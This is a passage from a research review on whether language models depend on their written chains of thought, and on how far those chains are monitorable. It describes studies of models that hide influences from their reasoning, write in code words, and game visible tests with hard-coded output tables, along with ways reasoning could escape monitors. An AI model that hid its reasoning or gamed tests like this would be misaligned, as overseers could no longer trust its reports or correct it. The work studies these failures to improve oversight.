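DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating R1, did not fit the pattern. It was less accurate than Gemma on every set, yet its error propagation was only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Renee Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning for its tendency to check its work, though any such effect would have come indirectly, through R1's transcripts. The edits were also in a different place, because this model reasons at length before it writes out a solution, and the experimenters corrupted the solution. The model may already have determined its answer by then.

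### What the same models can do without reasoning

Renee Jia and Mu conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores its own reasoning, so the text is useless to a monitor. Results from Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, make that hard to believe. Kurtulush had three open models answer 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, and 164 programming problems from a fifth (HumanEval), with and without reasoning. To prevent hidden working, the no-reasoning runs had a limit of 32 tokens for most tests, 64 for competition mathematics (MATH) and 256 for HumanEval, where the answer is a program. Accuracy without and then with reasoning was:

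| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B could answer only about 14% of GSM8K questions without reasoning. In the forced-continuation test, it first answered 55% of the questions correctly and still got the right answer after about 88% of the edits. Even if that 55% included every question it could answer without reasoning, those questions would make up only about a quarter of it. The two experiments used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. In most of the runs where the answer stayed correct after an edit, the model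 must have needed to write something. It could still read the question and redo the damaged calculation in later steps. A model can therefore silently bypass one step and still need written reasoning to reach the answer.

The gains on MMLU and ARC Challenge were small, at most 4.6 points. Kurtulush warns that these questions may have been in the models' training data, so high scores without reasoning don't prove that the answers are easy to compute. Qwen-2.5-7B had no net gain on ARC Challenge because reasoning corrected 39 answers and made 39 others wrong.

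HumanEval doesn't fit the pattern of the other results. Reasoning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points and raised Qwen-2.5-32B's by 23.2. Without reasoning, the smaller model also scored higher than the larger one, which suggests that formatting or the token limit affected the scores. Because a program is a kind of written working, these runs don't isolate what a model can do without writing out steps.

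### The ceiling of a task

All these measurements concern particular models, and a better-trained model might not need its reasoning at all. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which a transformer would need its reasoning however it had been trained.

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row and a list of n instructions rearranges them. The task is to find the final order, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group A₅. Each instruction is one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The final order is also one of 60, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. The task is easy with a pencil, because you can write down the order after each instruction.

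A good strategy for a model that doesn't write out its steps is to merge neighbouring instructions into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and 128 take seven. Longer lists need more rounds, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Some tasks avoid this limit because the order of the steps doesn't matter. For example, a network can add up a list of numbers in a fixed number of rounds by processing them all in parallel.

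He and colleagues make this precise by treating a pass through the network as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from input to output. They define the ceiling of a task as

ceiling(n; d, s) = the best accuracy of any circuit with depth at most d and size at most nˢ

where d and s stay fixed as the input length n grows. Their necessity theorem concerns what happens when an experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a copy of the question:

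accuracy after replacement ≤ ceiling(n; d, s)

The constants d and s depend on the model and on the method of replacement. Nothing from the discarded chain reaches the answer, so only the remaining passes contribute to it. The number of these passes is fixed, and each is equivalent to a circuit of fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of such circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth, so the model's accuracy must fall by at least the difference between its accuracy with reasoning and the ceiling.

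For the cups, the ceiling is at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ for any constant k, once n is large enough, so on long lists a model without its chain can do almost no better than guess. This result depends on a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if some of their gates can take a majority vote. NC¹ allows only simpler gates, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, as it does when merging in pairs. He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version of the conjecture, in which fixed-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large n. The theorem also assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, stores numbers with a precision that grows only logarithmically with n, and has a context that grows no faster than a power of n.

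The theorem doesn't rule out success on lists of 10 or 1,000 instructions, because at any one length a sufficiently large circuit could store a table of every answer. Kurtulush calculated how long a prompt must be before a related theorem, which needs no unproved conjecture, guarantees failure. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to solve the cups problem without a chain, giving them the correct running order at every position as a training target. Two-layer networks could follow about 8 instructions, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Networks that learned to write a chain solved problems of every length up to 128 instructions. Their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when random tokens, filler or a fixed template replaced the chain.

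That fall is less impressive than it looks, because it also happened on tasks with a ceiling of 100%. One of these tasks replaces the rearrangements with addition on a 60-hour clock, which needs no chain. When filler replaced its reasoning, Qwen3-32B, given four steps in ordinary language, fell from 62% to 1% on the cups problem and from 60% to 1% on the clock problem. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the clock problem. They acknowledge that the theorem gives only a ceiling, so their claim of exact agreement between theory and experiment goes too far. The loss shows that this model needed the chain, but not that every model would.

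A model can need reasoning simply because training never taught it the shortcut. On a third task with a ceiling of 100%, the small networks trained without a chain got stuck at 25%. They had learned the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the steps and guessed the rest. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on Multi-Step Reasoning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this by proving that, for a broad class of tasks built from smaller steps, a model that predicts answers directly needs exponentially more training examples than one that writes the steps out.

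He and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler on competition mathematics, where the ceiling is unknown. On MATH-500, this lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving it between 0.13 and 0.33. On AIME, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.69 on the 2025 problems and 0.82 on the 2024 problems. These results show how much the models depended on the content of their reasoning, though the theorem doesn't predict any of the numbers. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning on the 2024 problems, it solved 13%, 33% and 60% of them. The retained text contained the correct answer for 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems, so on hard problems the model usually had to write the answer in its reasoning first.

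### Frontier models without reasoning

Models are becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason, tend to reason better without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though they call ability without a chain of thought an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

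draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without reasoning. The post also calls on other frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has. A correlation across models doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, since newer models differ in many other ways. For anyone interpreting a necessity score, though, the cause matters less than the trend. A score from last year's model is a poor guide to this year's, even on the same questions.

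A change of architecture could also break the assumption that depth is fixed. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", and draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth is larger but still fixed, and the necessity theorem holds. If the number can grow with the length of the problem, the loops can do the serial work that the model would otherwise do in the text. An experimenter could then erase every written word without forcing the accuracy down to the ceiling. The theorem of He and colleagues would apply to such a model only if the experimenter also erased the internal states that it passes from one loop to the next.

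### Comparing two models

A difference in ability can make a comparison between models misleading, depending on the comparison's purpose. If the purpose is to find out how much of a given workload a model could do without visible reasoning, ability should count, because it doesn't matter why the model can skip its reasoning on those tasks. Two models' no-reasoning scores are then comparable if both models answer the same questions and get a fair chance to answer immediately.

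A claim that one model makes less use of its reasoning than another is harder to support. On GSM8K, reasoning added 68.0 points to Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy but only 53.9 to Qwen-2.5-32B's, so the larger model might seem to benefit less. But the larger model got fewer questions wrong to begin with. Dividing each gain by the share of questions the model missed without reasoning gives

68.0 / 76.9 ≈ 0.88 for the 7B model

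53.9 / 60.1 ≈ 0.90 for the 32B model

Relative to the errors that reasoning could correct, the two models gained about the same amount. (This ignores correct answers that reasoning spoiled.)

Comparing models only on questions that neither can answer without reasoning would control for ability more directly, but it can leave very few questions. Qwen-2.5-32B missed only about 44 of the 800 ARC Challenge questions without reasoning. Selecting questions separately for each model can make one model's set easier than the other's. The forced-continuation test drew only from questions the model had answered correctly, which on GSM8K were 86.5% of the questions for Gemma and 55.3% for Llama. Llama's questions were probably easier on average, so the gap in error propagation might have been wider on identical questions.

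Comparisons between models also have to remove the reasoning in the same way. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that some models do better without reasoning if the prompt repeats the question, so a plain prompt can understate what they can do. One version of Qwen3-8B that He and colleagues had trained further scored 15.7% on MATH-500 when random tokens replaced its chain of thought, and 27.4% when the chain was removed and nothing replaced it. If two models were tested with different methods, a gap of that size could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models.

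Scores based on edited text are even harder to compare, because models differ in how they react to unfamiliar input. He et al. built two transformers that write identical chains for the cups problem and always answer correctly. When they shuffled the tokens of the chain, both models still had the same information, but one answered every question correctly while the other's accuracy fell to chance. They had programmed the second model to give a fixed answer whenever the chain looked wrong.

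Tasks with adjustable length avoid some of these difficulties. Lanham and colleagues used addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, and the cups problem can have any number of instructions. An evaluator can plot each model's accuracy with and without reasoning as the problem gets longer, and compare the lengths at which the models begin to need their reasoning. If two models had the same curve without reasoning but responded differently to an edited chain, that would be much better evidence of a difference in reliance than two scores from a fixed test.

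## Do the scores agree with cases where the truth is known?

To test whether a score measures what it should, researchers would ideally apply it to cases where they already know how the model reached its answers. Nobody can read that directly from a network, so they have used substitutes. They have trained models to have a particular defect, compared scores with how often a model acknowledges a hint, edited the facts a model works from, and asked people to label transcripts. Each check compares the score with something known, but researchers rarely know whether the answer depended on the written reasoning.

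### Models trained to have a defect

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known defect so they can test whether a measure detects it. Liu and colleagues made theirs from OLMo-3-7B-Think, using three tasks: counting the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate, working out dates, and finding the largest connected block of ones in a grid. They trained a separate model for each combination of task and defect on 5,000 examples, and computed their necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity scores at four points during training.

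The post-hoc model's prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning that led to it. The encoded model learned to write its steps in code words. In the grid task, it wrote 0 as "plankton", 1 as "minnow", the grid as a "sea-chart" and an island as a "reef". The internalised model learned to write reasoning about a different task before answering.

Each score detected the defect it was designed for. As training went on, necessity fell in the post-hoc model, paraphrasability in the encoded one and substantivity in the internalised one, compared with a control trained on unaltered reasoning. But on the grid task, the paraphrasability signal was clearest at the early checkpoints and had weakened by the end, so someone who tested only the finished model might have missed the encoded reasoning. Substantivity should have stayed level in the encoded models, but on the grid and calendar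 tasks it still had not settled by the last checkpoint. Liu and colleagues suggest training for longer, although longer training also weakened the paraphrasability signal. They also report trouble keeping the encoded and internalised models accurate, which may explain some of the deviations.

The paraphrasability signal was also small. Healthy reasoning should score about zero, and the encoded model's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048 across the paraphrasing methods compared. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06, which is larger than the average effect. The score can therefore help detect a code across many transcripts, but it is weak evidence about any single one.

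A more serious weakness is that the defects came partly from the prompts, which Liu and colleagues kept during testing. When they removed the post-hoc model's reasoning to compute its necessity, the prompt still contained the correct answer, which almost any competent model could repeat even without special training. Similarly, the internalised model's ordinary reasoning was already about another task, and the substantivity test replaced it with more off-task reasoning. The two conditions were therefore nearly identical, and a score near zero was almost guaranteed. The signals grew during training, so the prompts probably don't account for all of them. Still, the results mainly confirm that the formulas behave as intended in extreme cases.

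Even for the post-hoc model, we only partly know whether the answer depended on the reasoning. The model didn't need its reasoning, but it could still have copied its answer from there.

### Models that acknowledge a hint

Jia and colleagues compared their measures with whether a model acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions with and without hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models judged whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the DeepSeek model.

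The entropy and gradient measures gave the same ranking. Qwen3-8B's reasoning left less uncertainty about the answer, and its answers were less sensitive to the prompt and more sensitive to the reasoning. KL-Nec, which measures how far the answer distribution shifts when a mask hides the reasoning, gave the opposite ranking. All the differences were statistically significant.

The significant results show that the two models differ on each measure, but not that the measures would rank other models correctly. With only two models, a measure unrelated to the criterion has an even chance of getting the order right. The agreement between the two gradient measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the length of the reasoning and both are shares of the same total, so one tends to fall when the other rises.

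KL-Nec may have been right. Suppose a prompt hints at answer B, and a model writes, "The hint says B, so I'll go with B." If its reasoning is masked, the hint is still in the prompt, so the model will probably still answer B, and its KL-Nec is low. A second model never mentions the hint but builds an argument for B and takes its answer from that argument, so its KL-Nec is high. The first model is more open about the hint but relies less on its reasoning, so its lower score is correct. Jia and colleagues attribute the reversed order to a bias in the measure, but their experiment can't distinguish a biased measure from an unsuitable criterion.

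*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) makes a related distinction between mentioning a hint and depending on it. Automatic classifiers that judged transcripts by these different standards disagreed most when the hint was somebody's opinion, since a model may politely acknowledge an opinion without being swayed by it. The judges in Jia and colleagues' test looked for acknowledged influence, which is a stricter standard than mention. But it still covers only what the reasoning discloses, and a fair standard for reliance would have to involve changing the reasoning.

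### Models that learn a shortcut

Following one model through training avoids the problem of comparing two unrelated ones. Jia and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with reinforcement learning on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess. The guess was correct 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% by repeating it. Under ordinary training, accuracy levelled off near 75%. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but the guessed number seldom appeared in its reasoning.

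They compared this with four modified forms of training. In each one, the model writes its responses and earns its rewards as usual, and only the step that updates its weights is different:

- The update mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation alone but prevents the update from strengthening the connections between the answer and the prompt.
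- CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction, and trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

All four made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often, and the measures changed along with it. Compared with ordinary training, the reasoning left less uncertainty about the answer, Grad-DE was lower and Grad-Nec was higher. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it both exposed the shortcut and partly prevented it.

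The rate of mentions is a rough criterion. Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the reasoning contained the guessed number. If the guess is right, a correct calculation will contain that number too, so a higher rate can also mean that the model has started doing the arithmetic. They also compared changing the guess in the prompt with changing it in the reasoning, and this comparison is better evidence that the modified training made the model rely more on its written reasoning.

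In the code-repair experiment, Gemma-3-4B received a faulty program and a few visible tests, and was rewarded for passing them. It could do so by fixing the program or by writing a table of the expected outputs. In one published example, the model is told not to write such a table but does so under all four training methods shown. With every method, the model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning discussed generic matters such as empty inputs and almost never revealed the table. The gradient mask didn't make the reasoning reveal the table more often. The other three methods did so by a wide margin, and they also lowered Grad-DE. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

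That agreement is partly a result of how Jia and colleagues label the cases. They count the shortcut as revealed when code for the table appears in the reasoning. The model can then copy that code into its answer, so the reasoning predicts the answer better and the answer becomes more sensitive to the reasoning. The measures may correctly indicate that the final program depends on the code drafted in the reasoning, but neither they nor the labelling criterion explains why the model chose to write a table.

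The most demanding test used a shortcut that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary reinforcement learning were about equally accurate on problems without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But as ordinary training went on, hints appeared less and less often in the reasoning. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning included the hinted value in about 90% of the cases where the model followed the hint. The entropy and gradient measures also distinguished the two models. So they tracked whether the hint's influence was visible in the text, as intended, but a good score did not mean that the model resisted the hint.

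### Same answer, different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates cases where the truth is known by editing facts in a model, producing two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version contains the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other contains the false fact that she is a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" fits the first version but not the second.

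They then gave one version both explanations and checked which one a measure scored as more faithful. The share of pairs in which the right explanation scores higher is the measure's causal diagnosticity, and a coin toss would get 0.5. The results for measures that apply to chains of thought were as follows, with Qwen2.5-7B before the slash and Gemma-2-9B after it:

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
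|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

(CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that matter most for the answer with those that matter most for the explanation.)

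Replacing the explanation with dots was the best test for Qwen on fact-checking and the worst for Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent test, with five of its eight results significantly above 0.5, though none exceeded 0.61. No measure did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions. Tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

These figures use changes in probability. When Zaman and Srivastava counted changed answers instead, early answering's score fell from 0.75 to 0.03 for Qwen on fact-checking. The formula counts ties as failures, and a yes-or-no measure usually gives both explanations the same result. If the results differed for only 6% of pairs and the measure ranked the right explanation higher in half of those, the score would be 0.03. The low score is good evidence that counting changed answers discards information, but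 not that the measure tends to rank the wrong explanation higher.

The edits didn't always work, so the explanation treated as faithful wasn't always faithful. In the main experiments, an edit was a new fact placed in the model's prompt. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, where the edits contradicted famous facts such as which city is the capital of France. The 0.94 for CC-SHAP on analogies is therefore hard to interpret.

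They also tried editing the network's weights, and report a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods' results for Qwen on fact-checking. That figure depends on two measures that scored close to zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation for the remaining six is about −0.4. The choice of editing method therefore affected which measures looked good. The filler test, for example, fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

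A more basic problem is that even a perfect measure of reliance could get 0.5 on this test. A model whose prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher can answer no without using either explanation. If it does, an accurate measure of reliance should give both explanations about the same score, and which one scores higher would be a matter of chance. The test is better suited to measures meant to identify the model's actual reasons.

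### Transcripts labelled by people

*FaithCoT-Bench* collects over 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed any they disagreed on or were unsure about, and discarded those they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 81.0 and 97.2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. The discussions and discards would have raised these figures.

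The experts couldn't see how the models computed their answers, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps or a one-sided explanation. They labelled about 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning and 58% as spurious, meaning the steps had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant material. A model can depend completely on a chain with a gap in it, so many of these labels are weak evidence of whether the model relied on its chain.

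*FaithCoT-Bench* also compares eleven detection methods using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms. In algebra, 26% of Qwen2.5-7B's chains were unfaithful, so a detector that called every chain unfaithful would score 41. Removing steps scored 23, early answering 29, paraphrasing 21 and adding mistakes 59. Two methods that asked a language model to judge the chain scored 72 and 73. Judges have an advantage here because they read the same text as the experts and can look for the same signs.

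Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, looked more closely at removing steps. The score they used is the average change in the answer's probability from removing each step in turn, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. They evaluated it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every unfaithful chain scores higher than every faithful one. For example, if two faithful chains scored 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfaithful ones scored 0.2 and 0.4, the faithful chain would score higher in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.25.

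On 633 chains from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.349, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.305 to 0.389. The unfaithful chain had the higher score in about 65% of pairs. Splitting the chains by whether the answer was right gave:

| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
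| Knowing whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the answer was correct, the score ran opposite to people's labels, and when the answer was wrong, the score was close to useless. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so removing steps has little effect, whereas removing steps from a rationalisation closely tied to a predetermined answer has more effect and gives a higher score. In their view, the score measures how closely the answer is tied to the text, which is not what people's labels measure.

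The first half of that account is convincing, and it fits what happens when experimenters delete steps from redundant chains. The second half is odd, because deleting a step shouldn't much affect an answer the model had fixed before writing. The average scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the questions differed in difficulty. Correct answers with faithful reasoning averaged 0.230, while the other three groups, including wrong answers with faithful reasoning, all fell between 0.371 and 0.405. The low-scoring group probably contains the most easy questions. On harder questions, a model is less certain, so deleting a step shifts its probabilities more, and the experts may also find more to object to in the reasoning.

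Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a test that didn't use the experts' labels. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with a hint at the correct answer. They kept the chains where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains for questions it had solved unaided. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the model had failed the first set of questions and solved the second, so difficulty could again explain the result, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not fully independent evidence. The model also may not have needed the hint, because Llama solved 59% of the questions it had failed when given another try without one.

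Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains better than any automatic score tested, apart from the language-model judge. In the version of the data used, 69% of the unfaithful labels were on wrong answers, but an earlier version gives 52%. Seeing a wrong answer may also have influenced the experts' labels. The documentation had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers until the maintainers fixed it in July 2026, so anyone who relied on it before then would have assigned each result to the wrong group.

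In an experiment directly relevant to model organisms, they told models to justify a given correct answer, much as Liu and colleagues did, and trained probes on the models' internal activations to recognise the resulting chains. The probes recognised these chains in all seven models. But in the two models with expert labels, the same probes could not reliably identify chains labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on the unmentioned hints did somewhat better in Llama, though only on wrong answers. Defects that researchers create by instruction may therefore be easy to detect but not much like those that occur naturally.

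### Gains on one measure and scores on another

If two measures captured the same property, training a model to score better on one should improve its score on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) tested this with a framework called FaithMATE, using three models, two datasets and six measures. Some of the measures were contextual (they work through the text the model reads) and others were parametric (they change the model's weights, as in the tests that unlearn a reasoning step). Training a model on one contextual measure didn't always improve its scores on the other contextual measures. Training on parametric measures gave more consistent gains on both kinds of measure.

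That makes parametric measures look like the better training target, as the FaithMATE results are meant to show. But they aren't necessarily better measures of reliance on the reasoning, since a model can use a fact without reading it in its own reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the FaithMATE study, concludes more generally that no single evaluation measure is enough for all tasks.

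Measures agree much more easily when they share an experiment. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same interventions in three ways, including the change in an answer's probability and the change in the logarithm of that probability. The correlations between the three scores were at least 0.67 for every intervention, and the two probability scores ranked the outputs almost identically. This is reassuring about how the scores are calculated, but if an edit produces text that confuses the model, all three will include the same error. Correlations between different models' average scores, across languages and types of question, were only 0.10 to 0.52. This could be because the measure is unreliable or because the models use their reasoning differently.

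Measures based on a network's internal activations can disagree too. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to compare the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after reasoning. The two sets overlapped considerably. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median fall, barely more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

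They interpret a large fall as evidence of a faithful chain. However, they tested only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, and their main measure removes features from the run without reasoning. If a model can answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia without reasoning, the same features may support its answer in both runs, so it could get a very high score even if its answer didn't depend on its reasoning.

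## If the reasoning was needed, does it show what drove the answer?

Even a perfect measure of reliance doesn't show what influenced the answer, which readers of a transcript often want to know. If a model screens job applicants, an auditor will ask whether an applicant's sex influenced the decision, and learning that the model needed its written reasoning doesn't answer that. Researchers first studied what reasoning discloses by planting hints in prompts.

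### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The features swayed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The chain of thought did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

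Later acknowledgement rates vary widely with the type of hint and the method of counting. When Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models, the models acknowledged 53.9% of the influential hints that offered somebody's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but final responses are also usually much shorter than the reasoning, so a keyword is less likely to appear in them.

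### Clues that take work to decode

A model can act on a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" in a single pass through the network, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that models omit such hints when they can answer without the reasoning, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it.

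METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) supports that view. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, and added a clue to the answer each time. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email containing a brainteaser, which the model had to solve before adding 4 to the result. METR also estimated how often each model could decode each clue without reasoning. The three clues it copied from earlier experiments were trivial for every model, meaning each model decoded them without reasoning at least 99% of the time.

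METR counted a clue as requiring reasoning if the model decoded it immediately no more than 1% of the time. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its decoding steps nor mentioned the clue.

That standard doesn't require the chain to be truthful about where the steps came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. The chain passes because the calculation is visible, even though the model gives a false source for it. When METR required the chain to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with hard clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues consistently, and it warns that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

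METR then built an automatic detector that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues. But these problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a sound derivation was already suspicious. If a patient's sex swayed a medical diagnosis, the reasoning might still look sound.

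### Four levels of necessity

METR's threshold of 1% applies to decoding the clue. Bürger and colleagues apply the same threshold to the answer, which is a weaker requirement, because a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer without needing it to take a particular factor into account. They define four levels of necessity, each of which includes the requirements of the level before:

- **Level 0:** The model need not depend on the chain to reach its answer.
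- **Level 1:** The model needs the chain to reach its answer.
- **Level 2:** The model needs the chain to process the factor of interest, because the factor's influence can't be applied separately.
- **Level 3.m:** Processing the factor takes at least m consecutive passes through the network, devoted mainly to that factor.

The diagnosis described earlier, where the model converts laboratory values in writing but uses the patient's age directly from the prompt, is at level 1. At level 2, age might slightly bias many of the written steps. At level 3.m, the model would have to spend m tokens in a row working mainly on age. Even then, the text it wrote might be about something else, as the filler-token experiments suggest. Bürger and colleagues nevertheless expect chains to become monitorable when m is large enough, and think Emmons and colleagues' experiments were very likely at that level.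 METR's harder clues probably were too.

To test for level 1, the paper makes the model continue directly from "The final answer is:" and requires the probability of the answer to be below 0.01. The paper's conclusion that the chain can't be a rationalisation is a little too strong, because the model could still settle on an answer halfway through and spend the second half justifying it.

### The excess fraction

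No experiment can show whether the patient's sex influenced one particular diagnosis. If the experimenter removes the patient's sex from the prompt and the diagnosis changes, the cause may be random sampling. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a small change to the prompt can still lead the model to generate different text. Bürger and colleagues therefore compare rates over many runs.

Let p₁₁ be the probability of the correct diagnosis when the model reasons and the prompt includes the patient's sex, and p₀₁ the probability when the model reasons but the prompt leaves it out. The excess fraction is

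R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

(If p₀₁ is larger than p₁₁, R is zero.) Suppose the model is correct in 50% of runs with the patient's sex in the prompt and in 40% without it. Then

R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

Out of 1,000 runs that include the patient's sex, 500 are correct. If the model can reach the correct diagnosis without that information in at most 400 runs, the patient's sex must have influenced at least 100 of the correct answers, or 20%. The true share could be as high as 100% if the model always used the patient's sex but could often have used other evidence when it was missing. The 20% comes from the same formula as the lower limit on the probability of necessity, applied to a different cause.

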